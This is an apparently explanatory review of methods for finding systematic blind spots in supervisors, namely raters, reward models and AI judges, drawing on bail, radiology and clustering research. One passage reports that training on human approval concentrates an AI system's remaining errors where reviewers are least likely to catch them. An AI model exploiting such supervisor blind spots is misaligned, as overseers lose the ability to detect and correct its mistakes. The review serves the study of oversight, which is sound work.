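# Finding a supervisor's unknown blind spots without labelled subgroups

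## What a supervisor's blind spot is and what counts as finding one

Developers train and check AI systems by judging their outputs. The *supervisor* is the person or model that marks a chatbot's answer as correct or incorrect, helpful or harmful, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that get good marks. The supervisor may be a paid human rater, a *reward model* (trained on people's preferences to score a language model's responses during training), an *AI judge* (a language model asked to grade responses or choose between them), or a weaker model whose labels a stronger one learns from. All of these make mistakes. A *blind spot* is a describable kind of case on which the supervisor is wrong much more often than on other cases, and in a consistent way.

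Often nobody has counted the errors on a kind of case because nobody has thought to list it. Researchers have built several automatic methods that search for such weak spots without a list. Most look for the errors of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and measure those errors against labels assumed to be correct. How well these methods would work on a supervisor depends on what counts as a blind spot and what counts as finding one.

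### Regions and error rates

Write s(x) for the supervisor's judgement of a case x and y(x) for the correct judgement. The supervisor errs when the two differ. A *region* R is any subset of the possible cases. It has a frequency p(R), the share of all cases that fall in it, and an error rate e(R), the share of its cases on which the supervisor errs. The overall error rate is a weighted average:

overall error rate = p(R) × e(R) + (1 − p(R)) × e(outside R)

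Suppose a supervisor grades 10,000 answers and gets 500 wrong, so it is 95% accurate overall. Suppose also that 200 of the 10,000 answers cite a source that does not exist, and that the supervisor misgrades 120 of these. Its accuracy is 40% on answers with invented sources and about 96% on the other 9,800, where it makes 380 errors. Answers with invented sources make up 2% of the total and account for 24% of the errors, but correcting all 120 of those errors would raise overall accuracy only from 95.0% to 96.2%. Someone who rechecked 100 answers at random would expect to find about five errors, and only two answers with invented sources, about one of them misgraded.

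*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blind spot as a set of inputs that share a human-understandable concept and on which the model does significantly worse. The shared concept matters because a high error rate alone is not enough. The 500 misgraded answers form a set with an error rate of 100%, but knowing that doesn't help anyone tell whether a new answer will be misgraded. How much worse the model must do is a matter of choice. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a threshold of ten points of accuracy in its experiments, which the invented sources would easily meet.

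*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. Three leading AI models graded the severity of tool-using AI agents' actions on a numbered scale, and each matched the reference grades more than 85% of the time. But all three gave level 4 to every sequence of actions that belonged at level 6. They registered the worst single action and missed that a later step had escalated it.

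### Random and systematic error

An error is systematic when features of the case predict it, and random when no feature does. If the 500 errors in the example had fallen at random, about 10 of them would have been on the 200 answers with invented sources, instead of 120.

Repeating a check reduces random error but not systematic error. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example about a house extension, in which a user wanted to know what building an extra storey typically costs. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not answer the question, although one of them gave a cost range per square foot. An AI judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three independent runs, but flagged it when also shown the passages. More runs without the passages would probably have given the same result, because the reply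 alone contains no sign of the mistake.

The difference matters even more in training. In one experiment from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), weak supervisors labelled science questions using only some of the features available to the student model, so the student could reproduce their errors exactly. It did little better than its supervisors, and it agreed with their labels more often than the labels were right. The researchers then took the correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. With enough data, the random errors cancelled out because they had no pattern for the student to learn.

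Theoretical work also shows that a supervisor's accuracy does not determine what its student learns. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyse linear students and construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's own error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The outcome depends on whether the supervisors' large errors lie in a direction that the student can represent.

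A blind spot is an easy pattern for a model to learn. Plumb and colleagues used this to make image classifiers with known blind spots. They generated pictures of simple shapes, chose a kind of picture (say, those with both a square and a circle), and mislabelled all the training pictures of that kind. The resulting models were about 99% accurate on other pictures and almost never right on the chosen kind. They found that wrong labels were the most reliable way to plant a blind spot.

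### Repairing, locating and naming

Papers on hidden weak spots often run together three achievements:

- *Repairing* means that the errors in the region become rarer, whether or not anyone learns where the region was.
- *Locating* means producing a rule that tells members of the region from non-members, including members that nobody has seen yet. Eyuboglu and colleagues call such a rule a slicing function: it takes a case with its label and returns 1 for "in" or 0 for "out".
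- *Naming* means describing the region in words that hold for new cases.

Each method described below needs judging on all three, because a method can succeed at one and fail at another. *Precision*, the share of flagged cases that belong to the region, and *recall*, the share of the region that the method flags, measure how well a method locates the region. If an expert rechecked all 10,000 answers and corrected the 500 errors, the repair would be perfect for those answers, but the list of errors would be a poor way to locate the invented sources. Only 120 of its 500 entries come from the region (24% precision), and it misses the 80 answers there that the supervisor graded correctly (60% recall). The list also contains no rule for judging new answers.

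A name can fail because it is too broad. Suppose 2,000 of the answers cite a source, real or invented. The name "answers with citations" covers the whole region, but only one in ten of those answers belongs to it. If the supervisor made errors at its usual rate on the rest, it would misgrade between 9% and 10% of the 2,000. An engineer who tested that name would see a mild weakness and might well stop investigating.

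A description of a blind spot can also fit the evidence and still be wrong about the supervisor. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. If a search returns only the misclassified 10%, the set has an obvious description, and a reader will wrongly conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. Testing the description on new examples can catch this error. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, after asking people to describe sets of images that two such search methods had produced. They collected more images that matched each description and counted the description as correct only if the model's accuracy on those images was far enough below its accuracy on the whole class. The number of original images that fitted a description was not significantly associated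 with whether it passed.

### Chest drains

The best-known hidden subgroup comes from medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The network scored 0.87 on ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). A radiologist then reviewed its mistakes and noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed were very often ones without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

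The radiologist labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set for drains, and 80% had one. The ROC AUC was 0.94 on those cases and 0.77 on the cases without a drain. The network's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time with a drain and 60% without. The link between drains and pneumothorax was a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the data but fails for some cases. It failed for patients without a drain, for whom detection mattered most, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

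One expert found the subgroup by recognising a pattern, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that an auditor may easily overlook a rare subgroup. The blind spot could also have been mistaken for a difference between the sexes. Earlier studies had reported that pneumothorax detectors perform differently on men and women, but *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that the gap lost statistical significance once the researchers balanced the test cases by chest drains, so drains explained much of it. Labels for drains remain scarce. For *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), researchers had to train a separate network to detect drains in one large X-ray collection and discard the images on which it was unsure.

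### Four datasets with known groups

Researchers want to compare automatic methods on data where they already know the answer, and most have used the same four datasets. In each dataset, some attribute of the input is correlated with the label, and each case has a *group label* that records its subgroup.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute linked to the label | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
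|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land in the background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not? | Male or female | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words in the second sentence | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs that have a negation word and do follow |
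| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not? | Mention of any of 8 demographic identities | 16, overlapping | 269,038 | Toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam (520 in a test set of 133,782) |

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues defined the groups for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto other backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, they used correlations they already knew or suspected. Each combination of attribute and label became one group. CivilComments is a collection of online comments. In the version from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, its groups are based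 on crowdworkers' reports of which identities each comment mentions.

The usual score on these datasets is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever listed group the model does worst on. With *standard training*, which minimises average error over all the training cases, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% on the worst group. Researchers can also use the group labels to check which examples a method has picked out. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) collect the training examples that a first model gets wrong and give them extra weight when they train a second. On Waterbirds, the collected set had 87.5% recall and 19.1% precision for the worst group. Giving these examples extra weight greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the set identified the group poorly, since about four in five of its examples came from other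 groups.

Worst-group accuracy depends on which groups are listed. Suppose the 10,000 answers from the earlier example divide evenly into ten topics, with the invented sources and the other errors spread equally among them. Every topic then has 95% accuracy, so worst-group accuracy is also 95%. Good results on the four datasets are therefore stronger evidence that a method can recover a group somebody had already thought of than that it can find one nobody has. Liu and colleagues concede that even their small set of group labels requires someone who knows of the correlation.

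### When the source of the labels is on trial

Researchers treat the labels in all four datasets as correct and use them to test the model, whereas a search for a supervisor's blind spots tests the source of the labels. This difference matters because the "correct" labels in such studies also came from some supervisor.

The chest X-rays are an example. Their labels came from the text of radiology reports, as *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, and nobody had verified them image by image. In a different collection, of bone and joint X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared the original labels with a radiologist's second reading. The original labels marked 92% of the fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease. The researchers suspect that radiologists leave unimportant findings out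 of their reports. Degenerative disease was the most common of the three kinds of abnormality they list, so this blind spot was not rare.

Toxicity labels have a better-documented fault. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that markers of African American English correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those ratings were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. Raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its dialect, so at least part of the fault lies in the rating. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a study that found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five Twitter collections. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts in the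 dialect as more toxic, but their own race made no difference.

An AI judge can make the same mistake across a whole class of text. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an AI judge rated them at 310 for overall usefulness and rated reviews by the model GPT-5.2 at 2,490 on the Elo scale used to rank chess players.

CivilComments shows how this affects a benchmark. Each of its toxicity labels is the majority vote of at least ten crowdworkers, which cancels individual raters' mistakes but preserves any error that most of them share. *WILDS* describes the collection of these "ground truth" labels as subjective. If most raters shared the prejudice against African American English, worst-group accuracy would not single it out, because none of the 16 groups is defined by dialect. The benchmark would score a model as correct for copying the prejudice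 and penalise one that had overcome it. Measured against its own labels, a supervisor has an error rate of zero in every region, so finding its blind spots requires some other *reference signal* to compare its judgements with.

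## Where evidence of a supervisor's errors can come from

No method can find the supervisor's blind spots from only the 10,000 answers and the supervisor's grades for them, even with unlimited computing power.

### Two worlds with the same data

Pick any region R and imagine two worlds. In the first, the supervisor judges every case correctly. In the second, it is right outside R and wrong about every case in R. The cases are the same in both worlds, and so are the supervisor's judgements. Only the correct judgements differ:

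first world: y(x) = s(x) for every case

second world: y(x) = s(x) outside R, but y(x) ≠ s(x) inside R

A method that receives only the cases and the supervisor's judgements gets the same input in both worlds, so if it reports R in the second world, where R is a blind spot, it also reports R in the first, where it isn't one. Randomness doesn't help, because a method with a 90% chance of reporting R when the supervisor is wrong there also has a 90% chance of falsely reporting it when the supervisor is right.

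Detecting invented sources requires evidence from outside the data. Suppose an answer cites a journal article and the supervisor marks the answer correct. The text of the answer and the grade are the same whether or not the article exists. A library catalogue, which is not part of the data, would show whether it does.

An assumption can take the place of outside evidence. For example, someone could assume that similar cases deserve similar judgements, and flag any similar cases that the supervisor grades very differently. This rules out some possibilities in advance, so the results are only as good as the assumption. This particular assumption would work badly for citations, because a real citation and an invented one may differ by a single digit.

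A search for blind spots needs a reference signal, an assumption, or both. The main possible reference signals are trusted labels, later outcomes, a second supervisor, and the supervisor's consistency across related cases.

### Trusted labels

A *trusted label* is a judgement of a case that researchers take as correct because it comes from a better source than the supervisor. The radiologist who checked the chest X-rays for drains supplied trusted labels. If the supervisor is wrong throughout R, one trusted label inside R is enough to rule out the first world directly.

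Trusted labels miss any region that the checked cases don't cover. If a region makes up 2% of all answers, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none from it. Expert time is expensive, so the choice of cases to check matters a lot.

For some tasks, no better source exists. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. These tasks lack clear evaluation criteria, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a set of safety tests reveals about how an AI system will behave once deployed. They add that training on human approval concentrates an AI system's remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An expert who shares the supervisor's blind spot will confirm its errors, so comparing their judgements will not reveal the blind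 spot.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert knows the right answer, but several experts can each reject a wrong one. A cardiologist may not know what illness a patient has but still be sure it is not heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure accuracy from such rejections.

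Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, where each option falls within one specialist's field. For each question, they pick a specialist at random and ask whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" gives a *complementary label*, which rules out one option without identifying the correct one.

Avoiding the rejected option is weak evidence that a system answered correctly, because most wrong answers avoid it too. A wrong answer coincides with the rejected option only once in K − 1 times on average. If q is the share of these questions on which the system avoided the rejected option, and A is its accuracy, then

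1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and so A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the rejected option 90% of the time is 70% accurate.

Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about four labels with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with sixteen options and 20% accuracy. In the experiments, GPT-5-nano scored 92.66% on medical exam questions against the full answer key, and samples of 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.67%. The typical error of a single estimate was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 300 ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from sixteen industries, complementary labels alone gave an estimate of 10.75% with a typical error of about 16 points, which makes it nearly useless. Combining the two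 kinds of label usually gave steadier estimates than either alone.

Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' replies from known answers, so the experiments test the statistics but not how often real specialists would reject a correct option. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may give biased or uncertain answers and may have overlapping fields.

The formula estimates overall accuracy, but a search for blind spots needs accuracy within particular regions. Because the specialist is chosen at random for every question, the formula also holds within any region that someone decides to examine. Suppose a supervisor chooses among four options and is 40% accurate in some region. Two hundred rejections from that region would measure the supervisor's accuracy there to within about 8.5 points, easily enough to distinguish 40% from 95%. Each time a specialist rejects the option that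 the supervisor chose, it also identifies a specific error, and a search method can use a collection of these errors to look for blind spots.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Some judgements are predictions that can later be checked against what happened. In a bail hearing, an American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether the defendant would come back to court. Court records later show who came back. Such records can cover hundreds of thousands of cases at little extra cost, and they can expose a mistake that every expert makes, because they don't depend on any expert's opinion.

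Their great weakness is that the decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that detained defendants practically always appear in court, so their attendance doesn't show what they would have done if released. A researcher with these records can see when a judge released someone who then failed to appear, but not when a judge jailed someone who would have appeared. Economists call this the *selective labels* problem. A company would have the same problem if its users saw only the answers a supervisor had approved, because it would never learn which rejected answers were good.

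Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves something close to the two-worlds argument for decisions of this kind. Without assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released, no pattern of decisions can show that a judge predicts badly, because the judge might have had private information that all of them would miss court. A judge's preferences can also look like prediction errors. A judge who releases riskier defendants of one type may understand their risk but mind less when they miss court. Unless some recorded characteristics affect the judge's predictions but not the judge's preferences, preferences can explain almost any pattern of decisions.

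### Bail judges in New York

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) made both kinds of assumption and tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013. Each judge heard at least 5,000 cases, and together they heard 243,118.

The researchers trained a model to predict failure to appear from the recorded charges, criminal history and demographic details, using defendants whom other judges had released. They then sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, without starting from a list of suspect groups. Splitting the records by every characteristic would have produced 134,062 groups with about four cases each, far too few to measure an error rate.

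For released defendants, they could count how many in each band failed to appear. For detained defendants, they worked out the highest possible rate of failure to appear. They could do this because New York assigns judges to cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and the lenient ones release people whom the strict ones would have jailed.

For example, suppose lenient judges detain 10 of every 100 defendants in a low-risk band and release 90, of whom 8 fail to appear. Even if all 10 detained defendants would have failed to appear if released, the total would be 18 in 100. Suppose a stricter judge sees similar defendants, detains 30 of every 100, and releases 70, of whom 6 fail to appear. Then at most 12 (18 minus 6) of the 30 defendants this judge detains, or 40%, would have failed to appear if released.

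Suppose the same judge also releases some defendants from a high-risk band, and half of them fail to appear. The judge has then jailed a group with a failure rate of at most 40% and released a group with a rate of 50%. Information that only the judge had cannot explain this, because a judge who predicts accurately, from whatever information, releases people whose risk is below some threshold and detains those above it. Every released group must then have an average risk below the threshold, and every detained group an average above it. The assumption about preferences is needed because the threshold must be the same for both bands. Rambachan and Ludwig, for example, compared defendants only with others of the same race and age group, so that a judge could be more lenient towards the young without failing the test.

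Between 12 and 14 of the 25 judges failed the test at the usual 5% significance level, depending on which characteristics the researchers allowed to affect preferences. After correcting for multiple tests, between 5 and 8 still failed, hence the headline finding that at least 20% of these judges make systematic mistakes. That figure applies only to the busiest judges, not to New York's judges as a whole. When the researchers also counted re-arrest as a bad outcome, at least 64% of the 25 failed.

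For every judge who failed the test, the largest violation lay in the two lowest or two highest bands of predicted risk. Every judge passed when the test covered only the six middle bands. Where the estimates were informative, they showed that judges treated the safest and the riskiest defendants as more alike than they really were. In most cases the largest violation concerned Black defendants.

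This is good evidence that outcomes can reveal regions of error that nobody specified beforehand. These regions are easier to locate than to describe usefully. A computer can calculate a defendant's risk band, but the description "defendants in the top fifth of predicted risk" doesn't help a judge know what to look for in the courtroom. Locating the regions may still be enough to correct the errors. Rambachan estimated that an algorithm would do at least as well as the judges who made mistakes at the extremes of predicted risk if it took over only those judges' decisions, and only at those extremes. Replacing the judges entirely could produce worse results, depending on the relative weight given to needless detention and missed court dates.

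The findings also depend on the assumption about preferences. The records don't include a defendant's family circumstances. If these affect both the risk of absconding and how harmful a judge thinks detention would be, a judge who predicts well could still fail the test. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so the judges' current decisions may differ from those studied.

Simply counting every disagreement between a judge and a predictive model as the judge's mistake would be much less safe, because a supervisor's correct decisions will often look like errors to an auditor that has less information. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines judges' written justifications for puzzling bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. The decisions looked puzzling because of errors in the forms, offences in other counties that were missing from the database, or details that only the judge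 had, such as one defendant's time in custody elsewhere. In all of these cases, the fault lay in the data rather than in the judge's decision.

### Doctors and heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied a similar decision, whether emergency doctors should test a patient for a heart attack. Test results exist only for patients the doctors chose to test, so the researchers trained a model on those patients and used it to estimate everyone else's risk.

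The researchers found errors in both directions. Doctors tested many patients whose predicted risk was low, and those tests found little. They also left many patients with high predicted risk untested, and later medical records showed serious heart problems and deaths among them. These records gave partial evidence of what happened to untested patients. The bail study could only bound the equivalent outcomes, because no comparable record shows what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

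A patient can die for reasons that a test would not have changed, so the researchers also used variation in testing that had little to do with the patients. As Rambachan notes, staffing constraints make doctors more likely to order stress tests on some days of the week than on others. Comparing similar patients who arrived at different times serves the same purpose as comparing lenient and strict judges in New York. Finding both too much testing and too little also helps narrow down the cause. A financial incentive to test might explain the overtesting and a wish to save money the undertesting, but neither easily explains both.

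Another drawback of relying on outcomes is that they take time to arrive. Bowkis and colleagues observe that later experiments have often corrected bad judgements in science. Physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until experiment and theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on this process to check whether an advanced AI system is safe. If a supervisor wrongly approves a dangerous system, the mistake may not be discovered until the system causes a catastrophe.

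### The faces that judges jail

A model of the supervisor's decisions can also show what influences them. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a neural network to predict from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would order detention. Its predictions were modestly accurate, with an ROC AUC of 0.625, because judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information. The face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest predictions, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

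Race, skin colour, age, gender and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. To find out what else the predictions depended on, the researchers generated pairs of artificial mug shots that were as alike as possible except in their predicted chance of detention. People recruited online guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance, and learned whether they were right. Their guesses were only slightly better than random at first, but rose to nearly 70% correct. When the participants then described the difference, many independently mentioned how well groomed the person looked. The researchers repeated the process with new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and this time people described a heavier or rounder face.

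Other participants rated real mug shots for how well-groomed and how heavy-faced the defendants looked. Judges detained defendants with higher ratings on either feature less often. The gap in detention rates between the top and bottom quarters was 5.5 points for grooming and 7 points for heavy faces. People who worked in a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern. Using many independent participants matters because a researcher looking at artificial faces may see whatever comes to mind, as people do with ink blots.

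The procedure comes closer than the bail study to naming an error, but it names an influence on decisions, which need not be an error. The network learned only from faces and decisions, so the two-worlds argument applies in full. If badly groomed defendants were in fact more likely to abscond, the same faces and decisions could have come from judges who were predicting well. Ludwig and Mullainathan had to look at differences in defendants' actual risk before they could say anything about mistakes, and even then they concluded only tentatively that the effect of the face reflects judicial error. Similarly, if a search finds that an AI judge prefers long answers, someone still has to establish that the longer answers are not better before calling the preference an error.

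### A second supervisor

Another person or model can judge the same cases. If the two supervisors give incompatible judgements on a case, at least one of them is wrong, and the disagreements may cluster in a kind of case that nobody had thought of. A second AI judge costs little, but a second human rater costs about as much as the first.

In the running example, suppose a second supervisor also grades answers as correct or incorrect, is 95% accurate everywhere, and makes its errors independently of the first. The two would disagree on about 8% of ordinary answers but on 59% of those with invented sources. Someone examining the disagreements would have a good chance of noticing the pattern, but couldn't tell from the disagreements alone which supervisor was wrong. If both supervisors had the same blind spot, they would disagree less often on answers with invented sources than on ordinary ones,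 which would make those answers look unusually safe.

A second supervisor is therefore most useful when it has different information or different habits. In the house-extension example, showing the AI judge the retrieved passages helped, while repeating its check did not.

### Consistency across related cases

Some errors show up when the supervisor contradicts itself. If two cases mean the same thing, the correct judgement is the same for both, so a supervisor that judges them differently must be wrong about at least one. The only outside information this requires is a rule that correct judgements must obey.

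Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed consistency checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for tasks where people can't say which answers are correct. In their tests, a chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecast sports records that moved in impossible directions over time. In a legal test, an AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. People can see that something is wrong there without knowing whether the defendant deserved bail. The models tested are now old, but the logic of the checks doesn't depend on them.

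Human supervisors can fail in the same way. Raters called fewer tweets offensive once they knew that the writer was using African American English. The words were the same, so the raters' judgements under the two conditions could not all be right.

These checks need no trusted labels, and a computer can run thousands of them. But someone has to write the rules, and a bad rule produces false alarms. For example, rewording a question may change its meaning slightly. Unless the researcher holds other characteristics fixed, a defendant with a longer record may also have some that properly count in favour of release.

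The checks miss consistent errors, and blind spots tend to produce consistent errors. If a supervisor never verifies citations, it will accept an answer with an invented source even after the answer is reworded. Both versions fall inside the blind spot and get the same wrong grade. To expose the error, a check has to compare a case inside the blind spot with one outside it, for instance by replacing a real source with an invented one and requiring the grade to fall. That check would work well, but probably only someone who already suspected that the supervisor ignores citations would write it.

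## Clustering cases within each label

A clustering algorithm sorts the cases into groups of similar ones, and people then examine the groups. No one has to suspect a particular blind spot in advance.

Clustering within a label is useful because one label often covers several kinds of case. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that "lung cancer" includes solid and subsolid tumours. They call it *hidden stratification* when a model does well on a label as a whole but badly on one kind of case within it. A neural network trained only on the coarse label may still represent the kinds differently. Before giving its answer, it turns each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar cases lie close together. If collapsed lungs with and without chest drains form separate clumps, a clustering algorithm can find both groups without any labels for drains.

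Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues built a method called GEORGE on this idea in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020). They argue that if a model does worse on a hidden group, that group must be at least partly separate in the model's embedding. The model computes its answer from the embedding, so two groups with the same distribution of embeddings would get the same accuracy. Suppose a class contains two groups of equal size, and the model is 90% accurate on one and 60% on the other. The second group then accounts for 80% of the errors, so even a crude split into right and wrong answers partly separates the groups.

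### How GEORGE works

1. Train a model on the coarse labels in the standard way.
2. Record each training case's embedding from the model's second-to-last layer.
3. Reduce each embedding to one or two numbers. On two of their four datasets, Sohoni and colleagues used UMAP, an algorithm that flattens embeddings while keeping neighbours together. On the other two they kept a single number, the case's position relative to the model's decision boundary.
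4. Cluster each class separately with a Gaussian mixture, which treats the class as several bell-shaped clouds and assigns each case to the likeliest one.
5. Choose the number of clusters.
6. Train a new model that does as well as possible on its worst cluster.

Step 5 relies on the *Silhouette score*. For each case, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is close to 1 for a case well inside its own cluster and negative for a case closer to another cluster. GEORGE tries every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest average score. When clustering in two dimensions, it then splits each cluster into five to find small groups that the first pass missed. A piece becomes a new cluster only if it has enough members and scores better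 than the same cases did before the split.

Step 6 uses *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues had applied to neural networks with known groups. Standard training looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over all n cases:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ measures how far the model's output for case xᵢ is from the label yᵢ. Group DRO averages the loss within each group g, which has n_g members, and minimises the largest of these averages:

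max over g of [ (1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the cases in g ]

Suppose 9,800 cases have an average loss of 0.1 and the other 200 have an average loss of 1.0. Halving the loss on the 200 lowers the overall average only from 0.118 to 0.108, but it halves the worst group's loss, which is what group DRO minimises.

Sohoni and colleagues give a geometric example with two classes, each with a common cloud of points and a rare one. In the first class, the common cloud is around (−4, −4) and the rare one around (4, −2). In the second, they are around (4, 4) and (−4, 2). As the rare clouds become rarer, standard training of a linear model converges to the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 0, which separates the common clouds well but puts both rare clouds on the wrong side. Group DRO gives the boundary 4x₂ − x₁ = 0, which puts all four clouds on the correct side and equally far from the line.

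Large networks can fit every training case, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves group DRO little to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that it worked only with measures against overfitting, such as heavily penalising large weights or stopping training early. With these measures, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points.

### Gains in worst-group accuracy

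Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on Waterbirds, CelebA, U-MNIST and ISIC. In U-MNIST, the model classifies handwritten digits as below five or not, and the researchers removed 95% of the 8s from the training data. In ISIC, the model classifies images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and about half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch.

| Dataset | Measure | Standard training | GEORGE | Group DRO with real group labels |
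|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| U-MNIST | Worst-group accuracy | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| ISIC | ROC AUC without patches | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |

GEORGE closed almost half of the gap between standard training and training with real group labels on Waterbirds, and just over a quarter of it on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by less than two points on both. The paper's headline gain of 22 points comes from a variant of the Waterbirds test in which the rare groups counted for more in the data used to pick the final model than in training. On ISIC, even real group labels hardly helped, and Sohoni and colleagues suspect that lesions without patches are simply harder to classify.

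Later methods have done better. One of them, ExMap, clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists its results without group labels as 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, so on these benchmarks clustering can come close to real group labels or even beat them.

### How well the clusters match the groups

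GEORGE was much better at repairing blind spots than at locating them. On Waterbirds, every run produced a cluster with at least 91% recall for waterbirds on land, but only about 19% precision. Liu and colleagues' list of a first model's mistakes had almost the same recall and precision for that dataset's worst group. This is unsurprising, because on Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE clustered cases by their position relative to the decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to picking the cases that the first model got wrong or nearly wrong. The results on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence that hidden groups form clumps.

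The other two datasets are proper tests of the idea. On U-MNIST, 80% of runs produced a cluster with at least 54% precision and 74% recall for the 8s. On ISIC, the clusters separated images with and without patches almost perfectly.

GEORGE also found a group in ISIC that the researchers had not been looking for. In 70% of runs, it split the benign lesions without patches into further clusters. In one of these clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The standard model's ROC AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign cases were limited to those that had needed a biopsy. This is the best evidence in the paper that clustering can find an unknown weak spot. People still had to name the group, which they recognised from records of how doctors had confirmed each diagnosis. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga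 and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods like GEORGE for finding groups of errors without explaining their cause.

### What the embedding leaves out

Clustering can find only differences that the embedding captures. On CelebA, clusters from the trained model's own embedding identified blond men with a precision of only about 14%. Sohoni and colleagues then tried BiT, an existing network trained on a huge collection of general images. Precision rose to 93%, and worst-group accuracy after retraining to 87.3%. But BiT did worse on the other three datasets, and on U-MNIST the 8s never formed their own cluster. The Silhouette score did not help choose between the embeddings, since it was lower for BiT even on CelebA, where BiT worked better.

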